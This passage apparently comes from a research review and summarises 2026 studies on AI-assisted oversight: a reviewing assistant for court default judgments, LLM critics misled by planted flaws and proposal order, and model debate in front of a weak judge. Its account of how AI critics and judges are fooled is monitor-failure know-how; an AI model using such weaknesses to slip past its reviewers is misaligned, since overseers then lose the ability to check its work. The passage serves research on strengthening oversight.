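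*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check court judgments against a list of requirements. Unaided reviewers did worse than the assistant on every requirement. With its help, reviewers sometimes accepted bad advice, but they gained more from the good advice than they lost from the bad.

AI critics can also be fooled by appearances. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of research proposals that differed only in one planted flaw. They often failed to pick the sound one, and their choices depended partly on which proposal came first. They also favoured specific detail and conventional methods, even when these caused the flaw. LLM judges had similar trouble recognising repaired chatbot answers.

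*When does debate help a weak judge* reports that, in tests on code and logic, most of the benefit of a debate between models came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals hardly changed the judge's accuracy. It recommends that anyone planning to use debate to produce rewards for a new kind of task first check whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims or just believes them. Planted errors like OpenAI's would help with the first check, and planted false alarms would help with the second.
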